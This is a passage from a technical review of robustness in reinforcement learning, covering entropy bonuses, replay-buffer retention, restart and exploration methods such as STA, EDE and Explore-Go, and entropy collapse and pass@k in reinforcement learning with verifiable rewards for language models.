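Ashlag and colleagues also derived a lower bound for changed dynamics, similar to Eysenbach and Levine's. It excludes any change after which the agent can never reach a state it used to visit, so it doesn't fully cover walls either. Adding policy entropy at the same α weakens this bound, but the bound may not be tight, and policy entropy often helped in the experiments.

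Their Theorem 4.1 shows that an exact result is impossible. Suppose a designer adds a term Ω(π, P) to the return, where Ω depends only on the policy π and the original dynamics P. Unless Ω is always zero, no set of altered dynamics has a worst-case return equal to the sum for every possible reward.

The proof considers a reward that is the same constant in every state. Changing the dynamics then makes no difference to the return, so the worst case equals the ordinary return and Ω must be zero for every policy and all dynamics. In the cliff example, if falling carried no penalty, the same gusts would not lower the same policy's return. A measure of protection against gusts therefore has to depend on the reward, and neither policy entropy nor state entropy does.

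Entropy can also expose an agent to rare disasters. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 10. The other gives −990 with a probability of 1 per cent and 20.09 otherwise, so its average reward is 9.99. An ordinary agent takes the safe action. With α = 1, a maximum-entropy agent takes the risky one almost half the time, because the averages are so close. It receives −990 in about 0.5 per cent of episodes. Its average return over the worst 1 per cent of episodes is about −490, compared with 10 for the ordinary agent.

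The average over the worst outcomes is called *conditional value at risk*. Theorem 4.2 shows that, for any α, there are tasks where an entropy bonus makes this average worse by as much as we like. It applies to both policy entropy and state entropy. The tasks are constructed, so the theorem doesn't show how often an entropy bonus has this effect in practice.

### Estimating where the agent goes

A program can calculate policy entropy directly from the policy's probabilities, but it has to estimate state entropy from complete runs, or *rollouts*. Ashlag and colleagues used an estimator based on how far each visited state is from its near neighbours. Its error falls like n^(−1/D), where n is the number of runs and D is the number of state dimensions. The error in the estimated return falls like n^(−1/2). In six dimensions, halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many runs for state entropy,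 compared with 4 times for the return. The researchers reduced the problem by measuring only a few features, such as the puck's position.

The bonus can also encourage the wrong behaviour when the program estimates entropy from very few runs. If it uses one run at a time, an agent that always takes the same long, winding route scores well because that run contains many different states. An agent that alternates between two short routes scores worse, even though it would cope better if someone blocked one of them.

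In the puck-pushing task, agents trained with estimates from only a few runs could end up less robust than agents trained with a policy entropy bonus. Their return on the original task hardly changed, so ordinary training scores would not have revealed the problem.

### Tasks that need precision

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows with a small example that an entropy bonus can do harm even with unlimited data. An agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest to a bad one. In the good state, the agent chooses again and receives a reward of 1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 for any other number. In the bad state, every choice gives a reward of −1.

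The best policy goes to the good state and picks a number close to 0. But a maximum-entropy agent with α = 1 chooses the bad state. For continuous actions, the entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of its width. In the good state, the agent has to stay within a range of width 0.2, so return plus entropy is about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61. In the bad state, it can use the full width of 2, so the total is about −1 + log 2 = −0.31. The bad state is better by this measure because it adds 2.30 in entropy and loses only 2 in reward.

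In this example, an α below about 0.87 would reverse the choice. SAC learned to go to the bad state, and PPO learned to go to the good one.

On the cliff, a detour makes sense because the agent expects to slip. Here, the agent could act precisely enough to earn 1, but the objective rewards it for being random. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen in any task with continuous actions. Adding intermediate states can make the maximum-entropy policy arbitrarily bad at a chosen state without changing the best ordinary policy.

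They then compared SAC and PPO on six control tasks, with five seeds each. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and hopping. The quadrotor result depended on how much precision the task required. SAC learned to fly a simplified model in which the thrust of two rotors was fixed, but it failed when it had to control all four.

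The entropy bonus, rather than a lack of data, seems to explain SAC's failure with the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network on the same data to estimate Q without the bonus. At a point where the vehicle was about to leave its path, this network gave the highest values to steering back and braking. SAC's own estimates were highest for an action that took the vehicle further from the path, because the states it led to offered plenty of entropy.

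They also modified SAC to use the ordinary estimates wherever the two sets of estimates differed greatly, which mostly corrected its behaviour with the vehicle and the quadrotor. The change is more useful for testing the explanation than as a practical algorithm, because comparing the estimates across all actions is unrealistic in large problems. Adjusting α automatically, as SAC usually does, improved results on some of the failing tasks, but SAC still did not beat PPO.

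The wall task shows why removing entropy altogether can also fail. PPO had no entropy bonus in these experiments. It moved towards the goal, got stuck in front of the wall and became less random, which made it even less likely to find the way around. SAC kept exploring and got past the wall.

Too much randomness can also cause problems after training. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for robot controllers, includes an attack designed to make the policy's actions more random. Small random changes can add up to unstable torques or missed contacts, especially when a robot has to hold a precise posture or handle an object.

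### Matching the randomness to the disturbance

The different kinds of randomness help with different disturbances.

| Source of randomness | Disturbances it can help with | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration noise whose cost the learner counts | Slips similar to those in training | Larger pushes, and any slip if the agent keeps learning after the noise has gone |
| Policy entropy | Small changes spread over many states | A block across the agent's only route, or a task that needs precise actions |
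| State entropy | A large change in one place, such as a wall or a moved goal | Too few runs to estimate it, or a state definition that hides the lack of separate routes |

Neither kind of entropy ensures that an agent can recover from an arbitrary state. For example, SAC agents often failed after taking over from other agents, despite their entropy bonus.

False sensor readings require another kind of penalty. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes methods that penalize the policy for responding very differently to similar inputs. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) bound how much an attacker can reduce performance by altering the inputs. Their bounds combine existing penalties with the KL divergence between the agent's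 normal action probabilities and those under the worst attack. An entropy bonus doesn't directly control this divergence, since a policy can be very random in two similar states and still favour different actions in each.

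## Ways to keep training data broad, and their costs

An entropy bonus broadens an agent's training data by changing the objective. Other methods keep the objective the same and change which experience the agent stores, where its episodes start, how it explores, or how the environment behaves. Some of these methods need a simulator that can be reset to any state, and some could break a real robot.

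### Choosing which experience to keep

Storing data more selectively doesn't change how the agent explores, so it adds little danger. An ordinary replay buffer discards the oldest transitions first and loses its exploratory data some time after exploration fades. de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2016), in *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention*, split the memory into two buffers. One holds the newest transitions, as usual. In the other, each new transition replaces the stored one with the most close neighbours, so the contents stay spread out over the states and actions the agent has tried. The program measures how crowded a stored transition i is by

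(1/n) Σ_j exp(−Σ_d (i_d − j_d)² / C_d),

where j runs over the n stored transitions, d runs over the dimensions of state and action, and C_d sets what counts as close in each dimension. For each training sample, the learner draws from the spread-out buffer with probability β and from the recent one otherwise.

They tested the idea on a simulated steel ball moved by magnets, with exploration that faded exponentially. They scored each agent from its usual start and, unlike in their 2018 experiments on the ball, also from several other positions and speeds.

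One experiment looked for the best mix of data by replacing some recorded transitions with simulated ones from random states and actions. With recorded data alone, the agent began to get worse after about 1,500 episodes, even from its usual start. With random data alone, it did somewhat better from other starts but much worse from the usual one. An even mix ended up better than either alone, both from the usual start and from the others.

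The two-buffer method needs no simulated transitions, and it beat an ordinary buffer of the same total size on both tests. Of the three values tested for β, 0.25 worked best, so three quarters of the training samples still came from recent behaviour.

In the 2018 experiments, random states made control of the ball worse. The difference from the 2016 mixing experiment may come from how narrow the ordinary data were. In 2016, the ordinary buffer held only the latest ten episodes and exploration kept fading, while in 2018 the buffer held 50 episodes and exploration levelled off at a tenth of its original strength.

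The drawback of the two-buffer method is computing time, because the program has to compare each new transition with all the stored ones. In their 2018 paper, de Bruin and colleagues call this too expensive for anything but small problems, and they test three cheaper rules:

- *Reservoir sampling* gives every transition so far an equal chance of being in the buffer. Once a buffer of size C is full, the agent stores its i-th transition with probability C/i, in place of a random old one.
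- An exploration rule tends to discard transitions in which the exploration noise changed the action least.
- An error rule tends to discard transitions that the critic already predicts well.

In the earlier example, where exploration ends at step 20,000, an ordinary buffer of 10,000 transitions has lost all its exploratory data by step 30,000. With reservoir sampling, about a sixth of the buffer is still exploratory data at step 120,000, and about 2 per cent at step one million.

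On the pendulum task, a reservoir of 10,000 transitions worked as well as storing everything. On the ball task, recent data worked best at 50 decisions per second but worst at 200, where storing everything or using a reservoir did better.

Under the error rule, the buffer discards data from a region once the critic predicts that region well. If the predictions later get worse, the data that could correct them are gone. In the 2016 experiments, this rule did worse than an ordinary buffer. Sensor noise also makes transitions look badly predicted, and when the sensors and motors were noisy, replaying badly predicted transitions more often gave consistently worse results than sampling at random.

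On six other simulated tasks, where exploration stayed constant, the choice of rule made less difference. The best results on all six came from keeping only part of the data. For a two-jointed arm reaching for random targets, the best buffers held less than a tenth of the data.

De Bruin and colleagues recommend storing all experience at first. If the agent learns much faster than the buffer fills, they suggest shrinking the buffer to roughly the number of steps the agent takes to reach 90 per cent of its final score. For the ball task, this rule gave a buffer of 84,000 transitions, which further tuning reduced to 42,000. They advise particular care with buffers that keep only recent experience when exploration declines, or when quite different behaviours earn similar returns.

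This advice is based on scores from episodes that begin in the usual starting states. An engineer worried about brittleness should also test the agent from other states before shrinking its replay buffer.

### Restarting from old states

Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), the method Lan and colleagues propose for takeovers, uses the agent's past as a source of starting points. It works as follows:

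1. At the start of an episode, the program either uses the normal start or, with probability p₀, a stored state from the agent's own past.
2. An episode from a stored state is much shorter than a normal one, because failures after a takeover usually happen early.
3. After each episode, the program scores every state by the total reward over the next 50 steps. It stores states that score well compared with others from the latest round of training.
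4. To choose a start, the program draws five stored states at random, leaving out any whose score is now too low by the agent's current standards. It picks the one with the lowest Q(s, π(s)), which is the return the agent now expects from that state.

Past success from a state suggests that recovery is possible, and a low value estimate suggests that the current agent would struggle there. The score combines the two, so the method favours states the agent used to handle well but now expects to do worse from.

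Lan and colleagues added STA to SAC and repeated their takeover tests. The table compares the resulting failure rates on Humanoid with those of agents trained from the states of 16 other SAC agents.

| Agent that ran first | Ordinary SAC | SAC with states from 16 agents | SAC with STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| TD3 | 33.6% | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| PPO | 48.8% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Hardened PPO | 83.8% | 58.1% | 25.2% |

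Across Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, STA cut the failure rate more than threefold in nine of twelve combinations. The return from the normal start did not fall on any of the three robots. STA used the same three million training steps as ordinary SAC, whereas first training 16 other agents brings the total to 51 million.

On Hopper, training on states from other agents worked better than STA. The failure rate after takeovers from SAC was 2.6 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent for STA. Lan and colleagues suggest that a one-legged robot has few ways to hop, so 16 agents cover most of them.

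Much of the benefit on Humanoid came from choosing difficult states. When the program picked a stored state at random, the failure rate after takeovers from SAC was 19.7 per cent. The rate fell to 8.5 per cent when the program picked the state with the lowest estimated value out of two candidates, and to 5.8 per cent with five candidates. The choice made less difference on Hopper, where the value estimates for familiar and unfamiliar states were similar.

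Even random restarts helped far more than keeping every old transition in the buffer, which had barely reduced the rate. An old transition records what an earlier policy did, whereas a restart makes the current policy act from the old state and so tests whether it can still handle that state.

The method requires a simulator that can restore any stored state. Restoring a real robot to a mid-stride state would mean setting every joint to the right position and speed.

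### Exploring where the agent is uncertain

In their grid world, Jiang and colleagues encouraged exploration by counting how often the agent had tried each action. Counting works poorly with camera images because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Their method for neural networks, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), instead estimates uncertainty from disagreement among the ensemble's members.

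The network has several output branches, which start from different random weights and train on different batches of data. Each branch predicts a spread of possible returns for every action, described by N *quantiles*, which mark off equally likely parts of the range. Let θ_j(s, a) be the j-th quantile. EDE splits the uncertainty about an action into two parts:

σ²_epi(s, a) = E_j[Var_θ(θ_j(s, a))],

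σ²_ale(s, a) = Var_j[E_θ(θ_j(s, a))].

Here the subscript θ marks a variance or average taken across branches, and j marks one taken across quantiles. The first part, *epistemic* uncertainty, comes from a lack of data. The second, *aleatoric* uncertainty, comes from chance, and more data won't remove it.

For example, suppose two branches each predict two quantiles of the return. If both predict 0 and 10, their predictions match but the return is uncertain, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 25. If one predicts 4 and 4 while the other predicts 6 and 6, neither predicts any randomness but their predictions differ, so the epistemic part is 1 and the aleatoric part is 0. EDE adds a bonus only for the epistemic part, so the agent isn't drawn repeatedly to actions with random returns whose odds it has already learned.

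EDE also runs several copies of the agent in parallel to collect data and gives each copy a different exploration bonus, so some copies keep exploring until training ends.

Jiang and colleagues tested EDE on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and on Crafter, a survival game that also generates new worlds. EDE chooses actions directly from value estimates, without a separate policy or a model of the environment, and in 2023 it was the first method of this kind to reach the best results on both. The tests used new levels, so they are only indirect evidence about recovery from a push. Jiang and colleagues see a connection, however, because an agent in a new level often blunders into poor positions that simple exploration seldom reaches in training.

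Newer work uses similar ideas to prepare agents for new reward functions. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) found that agents needed less data when they explored where value estimates were uncertain. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that spreads the agent's data over many behaviours and adds a reward to encourage sensible ways of walking. Agents trained with such methods might also recover better from disturbances, but this would need testing.

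Another approach, from *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026), keeps a policy exploring without any bonus by scoring it on the best of M attempts. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.75 to the first being the rewarded one. With one attempt, it should always choose the first. With two attempts, repeating the same choice gains nothing, and the best policy picks the first action 75 per cent of the time. This raises the chance of at least one reward from 75 to about 81 per cent.

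In most tasks the agent can't go back and try again, so the algorithm uses its value estimates to stand in for the extra attempts. On small versions of Atari games, it earned more reward than PPO with an entropy bonus and kept a higher policy entropy. Its policy should still narrow eventually, because once the agent knows which action is best, it does best by taking that action every time.

### Exploring before each episode

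*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) puts the exploration at the beginning of each episode. The agent first explores for a random number of steps between 0 and K, ignoring reward. The state it reaches becomes the start of the real episode, and the learner trains only on what follows. Because the agent gets to the new start by itself, the method doesn't need a simulator that can jump between states. It also works with on-policy methods such as PPO, because all the training data still come from the current policy.

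Random moves before each episode can break a false correlation, as a small example shows. An agent starts on one of the four arms of a cross and has to reach the centre. In training, each starting arm has its own background colour, so along every best route the agent can choose the right move from the colour alone. PPO learned the training versions almost perfectly but was unreliable with a new colour. When each episode began after up to eight random moves, the agent encountered each colour on every arm. It learned more slowly but did much better with new colours. The failure with new colours is close to policy confounding, although a new background changes the environment itself and not only the agent's route.

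On Procgen, Explore-Go made no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games, and seemed to help in three and do slight harm in two. Random moves don't take an agent far in these games, so Weltevrede and colleagues had a second agent, trained to seek out novelty, explore for up to 200 steps per episode. They suspect that this agent explored poorly. In the three games where Explore-Go seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so the situation changes even if the player hardly moves.

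In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) studied why broader data sometimes help so little. They used Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms where the start, the goal and the doorways vary. They trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 others whose combinations of doorways and goal did not occur in training.

Adding random transitions to a DQN's buffer slightly improved its results on new layouts but made its value estimates less accurate. A DQN with EDE's parallel copies explored more of the training layouts than Explore-Go did, but it did worse on the new layouts and its value estimates had much larger errors. Increasing the exploration bonus of an ordinary DQN had a similar effect.

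The likely reason is that each Q-learning update uses the highest estimate at the next state. After a single exploratory step to a new square, that estimate may be only a guess, but the learner trains on it as if it were correct. With Explore-Go, the agent keeps following its own policy from the new square, so real outcomes correct the estimates. STA may benefit from the same effect.

Weltevrede and colleagues say their results don't fully isolate this trade-off between coverage and accuracy. But they compared all methods after the same total number of steps, and Explore-Go trained on fewer of those steps, so its advantage can't come from more data.

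Explore-Go's main drawback is that the agent discards up to 200 steps per episode when K is 200, about 100 on average. PPO with Explore-Go also scored lower than ordinary PPO on the training layouts in Four Rooms. Most of the successful tests involved reaching a particular place or position, and the method may work less well for other goals.

### Wider starts, varied physics and an opponent

If the designer controls the environment, the simplest change is to start episodes from a wider range of states. Rajeswaran and colleagues used varied starts to teach robots to recover from pushes. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) measured the effect of the range's width. They trained simulated robots with TD3 and drew each joint's starting angle at random from a fraction κ of its full range. The table shows the average return of their two-legged walker, where κ = 0 means the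 usual, very narrow range.

| κ in the test | Trained on the usual starts | Trained with the same κ as in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 0.3 | 644 | 2,359 |
| 0.5 | 199 | 1,793 |
| 0.7 | 61 | 1,256 |
| 1 | 10 | 585 |

At κ = 0.3, the walker trained on the usual starts lost about three quarters of its return. The one trained on wider starts recovered much better, so the gap between them is mostly due to brittleness rather than extra difficulty.

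Reda and colleagues found that training from a wider range of starting states usually slowed learning and lowered the final return. But they tested each of these agents on the wide range it had trained on, which is harder than the usual start. The drop from 2,459 to 2,359 therefore doesn't show how much lower the second walker's return would be from the usual start.

The benefit also depends on the robot's body. Broader training data did not help HalfCheetah. When tested from the widest range of starting states, it scored 2,118 after ordinary training and 2,002 after training on that range. Reda and colleagues point out that this robot is stable once it has fallen, so it soon ends up in similar positions wherever it begins.

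*Domain randomization* varies the environment, for example by giving a simulated robot a different mass, friction or appearance in each episode. Weltevrede and colleagues describe the aim as making the training range wide enough to include the conditions the agent will meet later.

In the one-dimensional system from earlier, this means drawing k at random in

x′ = kx + u.

Changing k can also take the agent to new states. Under the policy u = −0.7x, with pushes of up to 0.05 per step, x stays within 0.1 of the target when k is 1.2. When k is 1.6, each deviation shrinks by only 10 per cent per step, and repeated pushes can carry x as far as 0.5 from the target.

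The drawback is that one policy has to work for every k. If k is always 1.2, the policy u = −1.2x removes any deviation in a single step. If k can be anything from 1.2 to 1.6, the safest policy of this form is u = −1.4x, which leaves up to a fifth of each deviation after one step, and the full fifth when k is 1.2. If k can be anything from 0.2 to 2.4, no policy of this form keeps the system stable for every k. An agent with memory could avoid some of this loss by working out k from how the system responds.

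*Robust adversarial training*, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a second agent to choose the disturbances. This adversary applies forces to the robot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The two take turns learning, so the adversary keeps searching for forces that the current policy handles badly. Pinto and colleagues reported that the resulting policies coped better with changes in mass and friction than ordinarily trained policies, and performed better even with no adversary present.

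An adversary can reach states that random pushes of the same size rarely reach. With k at 1.2 and u = −0.7x, random pushes between −0.05 and 0.05 keep x near the target, with a standard deviation of about 0.033. An adversary that always pushes outwards by 0.05 holds x at 0.1, three standard deviations from the target.

The designer has to limit the adversary's strength. If the motor's largest action is 0.2, an adversary that can push by 0.25 wins from any state, and the agent can learn little from losing. Even with a well-chosen limit, the training protects only against the kinds of force the adversary can apply, and the adversary may not find them all. In the Go experiments, KataGo was still vulnerable to the next adversary after nine rounds of alternating training.

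### Comparing the costs

| Method | Data it adds | Disturbance it may help with | Simulator that can set the state? | Effect on normal return | Danger on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out buffer or reservoir | None, but it keeps early exploration | A return to states visited earlier | No | Can fall in tasks that need precision | Little beyond ordinary training |
| STA | New runs from the agent's past states | Takeovers and unfamiliar postures | Yes | No loss on three simulated robots | Restoring a moving robot's state is impractical |
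| EDE | Actions whose value is uncertain | Rarely visited states, though tests used new levels | No | Good on its benchmarks | High, since untried actions may do damage |
| Explore-Go | Runs from states the agent explored its way to | Unfamiliar positions, though tests used new layouts or levels | No | Slower learning and sometimes a lower score | High, since every episode may begin with exploration |
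| Wider starts | Runs from more postures | A changed start, and sometimes pushes | Usually | Not measured separately in the 2020 study | Someone has to place the robot safely |
| Domain randomization | Runs under varied physics | Changed mass, friction or appearance | No, but its physics must be adjustable | Some loss if one policy has to suit every case | Low if training stays in simulation |
| Adversary | Runs under the most harmful forces it finds | Pushes and some changes in physics | No, but it must allow added forces | Can fall if the adversary is too strong | High, since it tries to make the robot fail |

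Storing old data is the least risky of these methods for a robot that has to learn in the real world, but the data covers only what the robot has already done. An engineer with a good simulator can use the riskier methods in simulation and put only the finished policy on the robot. The policy's ability to recover then depends partly on how closely the simulator matches the real robot.

### Wasted capacity and unrecoverable states

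Broader data can waste a network's capacity on states the agent will never need. With the magnetic ball, broader data made control worse, although a lack of capacity was not the whole reason. The 2016 experiments suggest a compromise of taking most training samples from the usual path and a minority from elsewhere. The Four Rooms results suggest that the extra data should also come with accurate value estimates, because fitting wrong values can teach a network new false patterns.

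A randomly chosen state may also be one that no policy can recover from. This may be true of some of the walker's widest starts, which would partly explain why even the agent trained on them scored only 585.

How much training time unrecoverable starting states waste depends on when episodes end. Suppose a robot cannot recover from half of its starting states and falls after 20 steps, while a successful run lasts 1,000. The unrecoverable starts take up about 2 per cent of the steps if a fall ends the episode, but half if every episode runs for 1,000 steps. These failures can still help the robot learn which states to avoid.

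*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes an exploration policy that starts from states in the replay buffer and steers a humanoid towards states where predictions about recovery are uncertain. The policy avoids states where the predicted risk of failure is high and the uncertainty is low, but it can still try a state that looks dangerous if the prediction is uncertain. A fallback policy then takes over from each new state, and the outcome is added to the dataset.

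A fallback policy's failure doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, since a better policy might have recovered. Similarly, STA stores a state only if the agent once did well from there, so it leaves out recoverable states where the agent has always failed.

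## Language models and robot models trained on top of broad data

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights and learned everything from their own experience in one environment. Engineers now often start from a *pretrained* model, already trained on a large and varied collection of text, images or robot recordings, and train it further on a narrower task. A pretrained model may have learned how to act in situations that its own behaviour would never lead it into. The further training could erase this knowledge or leave it intact but unused.

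### What counts as a path for a pretrained model

A language model writes text as a series of *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) treats the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The usual path is then the answers the model normally writes.

| Model | State | Action | Possible perturbations |
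|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator | The prompt and the text so far | The next token | A reworded question, or a wrong step inserted into a half-written answer |
| Tool-using agent | The same, plus results from tools such as a search engine | The next token, which may be part of a command to a tool | A renamed command, or a search that returns an error |
| Robot model | Camera images, the robot's position and an instruction | A movement | A moved lamp, a shifted object or a different starting pose |

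When a language model generates text without tools, each new state is the previous one plus the token the model just chose, so after the prompt, only its own random choices can lead it into unfamiliar states. A tool-using agent can also reach unfamiliar states when a website changes or a program returns an error that never came up in training.

Much of the evidence on language models comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a maths or programming problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If one answer in eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38.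 If all eight are correct, every advantage is 0.

### Entropy falls while accuracy rises

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming problems, without an entropy bonus. Policy entropy fell steeply and then slowly approached zero, while accuracy on test problems rose steeply and then levelled off. In runs of 2,400 updates, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 updates.

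They found that one simple curve fitted the two quantities closely:

R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, accuracy is 33 per cent when H is 1, 44 per cent when H is 0.5, and 50 per cent when H is 0. The curve therefore implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when it has no entropy left. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point.

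This formula is a fit to measurements, and Cui and colleagues don't derive it from theory. What they derive is how fast entropy falls. Let z(a) be the score that the softmax function receives for token a. The slope of the entropy with respect to z(a) is −π(a)(log π(a) + H). Multiplying each slope by the change in that score and adding them up gives

change in H ≈ −Cov(log π(a), change in z(a)),

where Cov is the covariance over the model's own choices. Policy gradient methods raise the scores of tokens with positive advantages, so, as in the earlier two-action example, rewarding a likely token lowers entropy and rewarding an unlikely one raises it.

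In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the measured covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. The weak correlations in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* are a reason for caution. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also argues that the estimate used in practice wrongly treats different states as equivalent. Cui and colleagues say the fitted curve may not be universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with different starting models or off-policy data.

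Accuracy rises quickly and levels off while entropy falls quickly and levels off, so a smooth curve would probably fit the pair whatever the cause. A close fit therefore can't show that the loss of entropy stops accuracy from improving. Experiments that change entropy directly are better evidence. Cui and colleagues restrained updates for the tiny share of tokens with the highest covariance. Late in training, entropy was still more than ten times as high as with ordinary GRPO, and the average score on seven maths tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one.

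An ordinary entropy bonus did not help. Small bonuses barely changed entropy, a large one made it explode, and one in between kept it stable but gave no better accuracy than other methods. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes entropy explosion as a problem in its own right, because too much randomness obscures the learning signal.

Later comparisons suggest that entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods at two model sizes and finds that their ranking by entropy doesn't match their ranking by test score. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, but its models solved 61 and 71 per cent of the problems in the standard MATH500 test. Another run used Clip-Cov, one of the two methods that Cui and colleagues designed to preserve entropy. Its accuracy on the same test fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps,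 as its answers grew until they hit the length limit.

None of these scores measures brittleness. They come from ordinary, undisturbed problems, and on the fitted curve accuracy is highest when entropy is zero.

### Solving fewer problems in many attempts

Researchers measure the loss of variety with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves one 90 per cent of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

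Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on maths, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their starting models when given one attempt or a few, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

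Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The starting model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

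Low entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model sample more randomly until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Sampling more randomly evidently can't restore everything that training has made unlikely.

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce, without giving it new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the claim that it adds no new abilities. They tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some of these became solvable during training. The total number of solvable problems still fell, because the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of others.

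Some of the apparent gains could be due to chance or to small improvements. A model that solves a problem three times in a thousand attempts has a 46 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. But Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on tracking individual problems. When they allowed updates only on problems where all eight of the model's training attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder tests.

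Their explanation is that most ordinary updates can't improve pass@256. If one attempt in eight succeeds, a model with that estimated success rate is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on the problem can then only make the favoured answers more likely. In their main run, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept most of the benefit and lost less variety.

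Chen and colleagues turned this into a training rule called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which skips problems the model already solves often enough. The table compares BBG with GRPO.

| Model | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
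| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

BBG kept the variety that GRPO lost but scored slightly lower on a single attempt. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point rise over the starting model on that test equals three problems. The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and a single training set.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that other methods have no successful answer to reinforce when the model never solves a problem in training. Under GRPO, if all eight answers in a group fail, each has an advantage of 0 and they cause no update. Chen and colleagues got round this by giving each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so that training made the sampled wrong answers less likely. The curriculum paper instead argues for a suitable sequence of training problems.

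Another option is to change the objective. Standard training maximizes the average success rate p, while *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves towards maximizing the average of log p. The slope of log p is 1/p times the slope of p, so a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time gets a weight of 100, and one it solves half the time gets a weight of 2. The new objective is equivalent to a mixture of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, repeated attempts were up to 20 times more efficient under this method than under GRPO.

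Pass@1 alone can't show any of this, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends also reporting which problems the starting model could solve and the trained model can't.

### Openings the model no longer uses

A model might stop producing a solution because it has forgotten how to carry it out, or because it no longer starts it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) distinguished these causes using Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, the player can start with 4 × 7 = 28 and subtract 9 − 5, or start with 9 − 5 = 4, multiply by 7 and subtract the other 4. A computer can list every valid solution, so Zhou and Li knew exactly which ones the model had stopped using.

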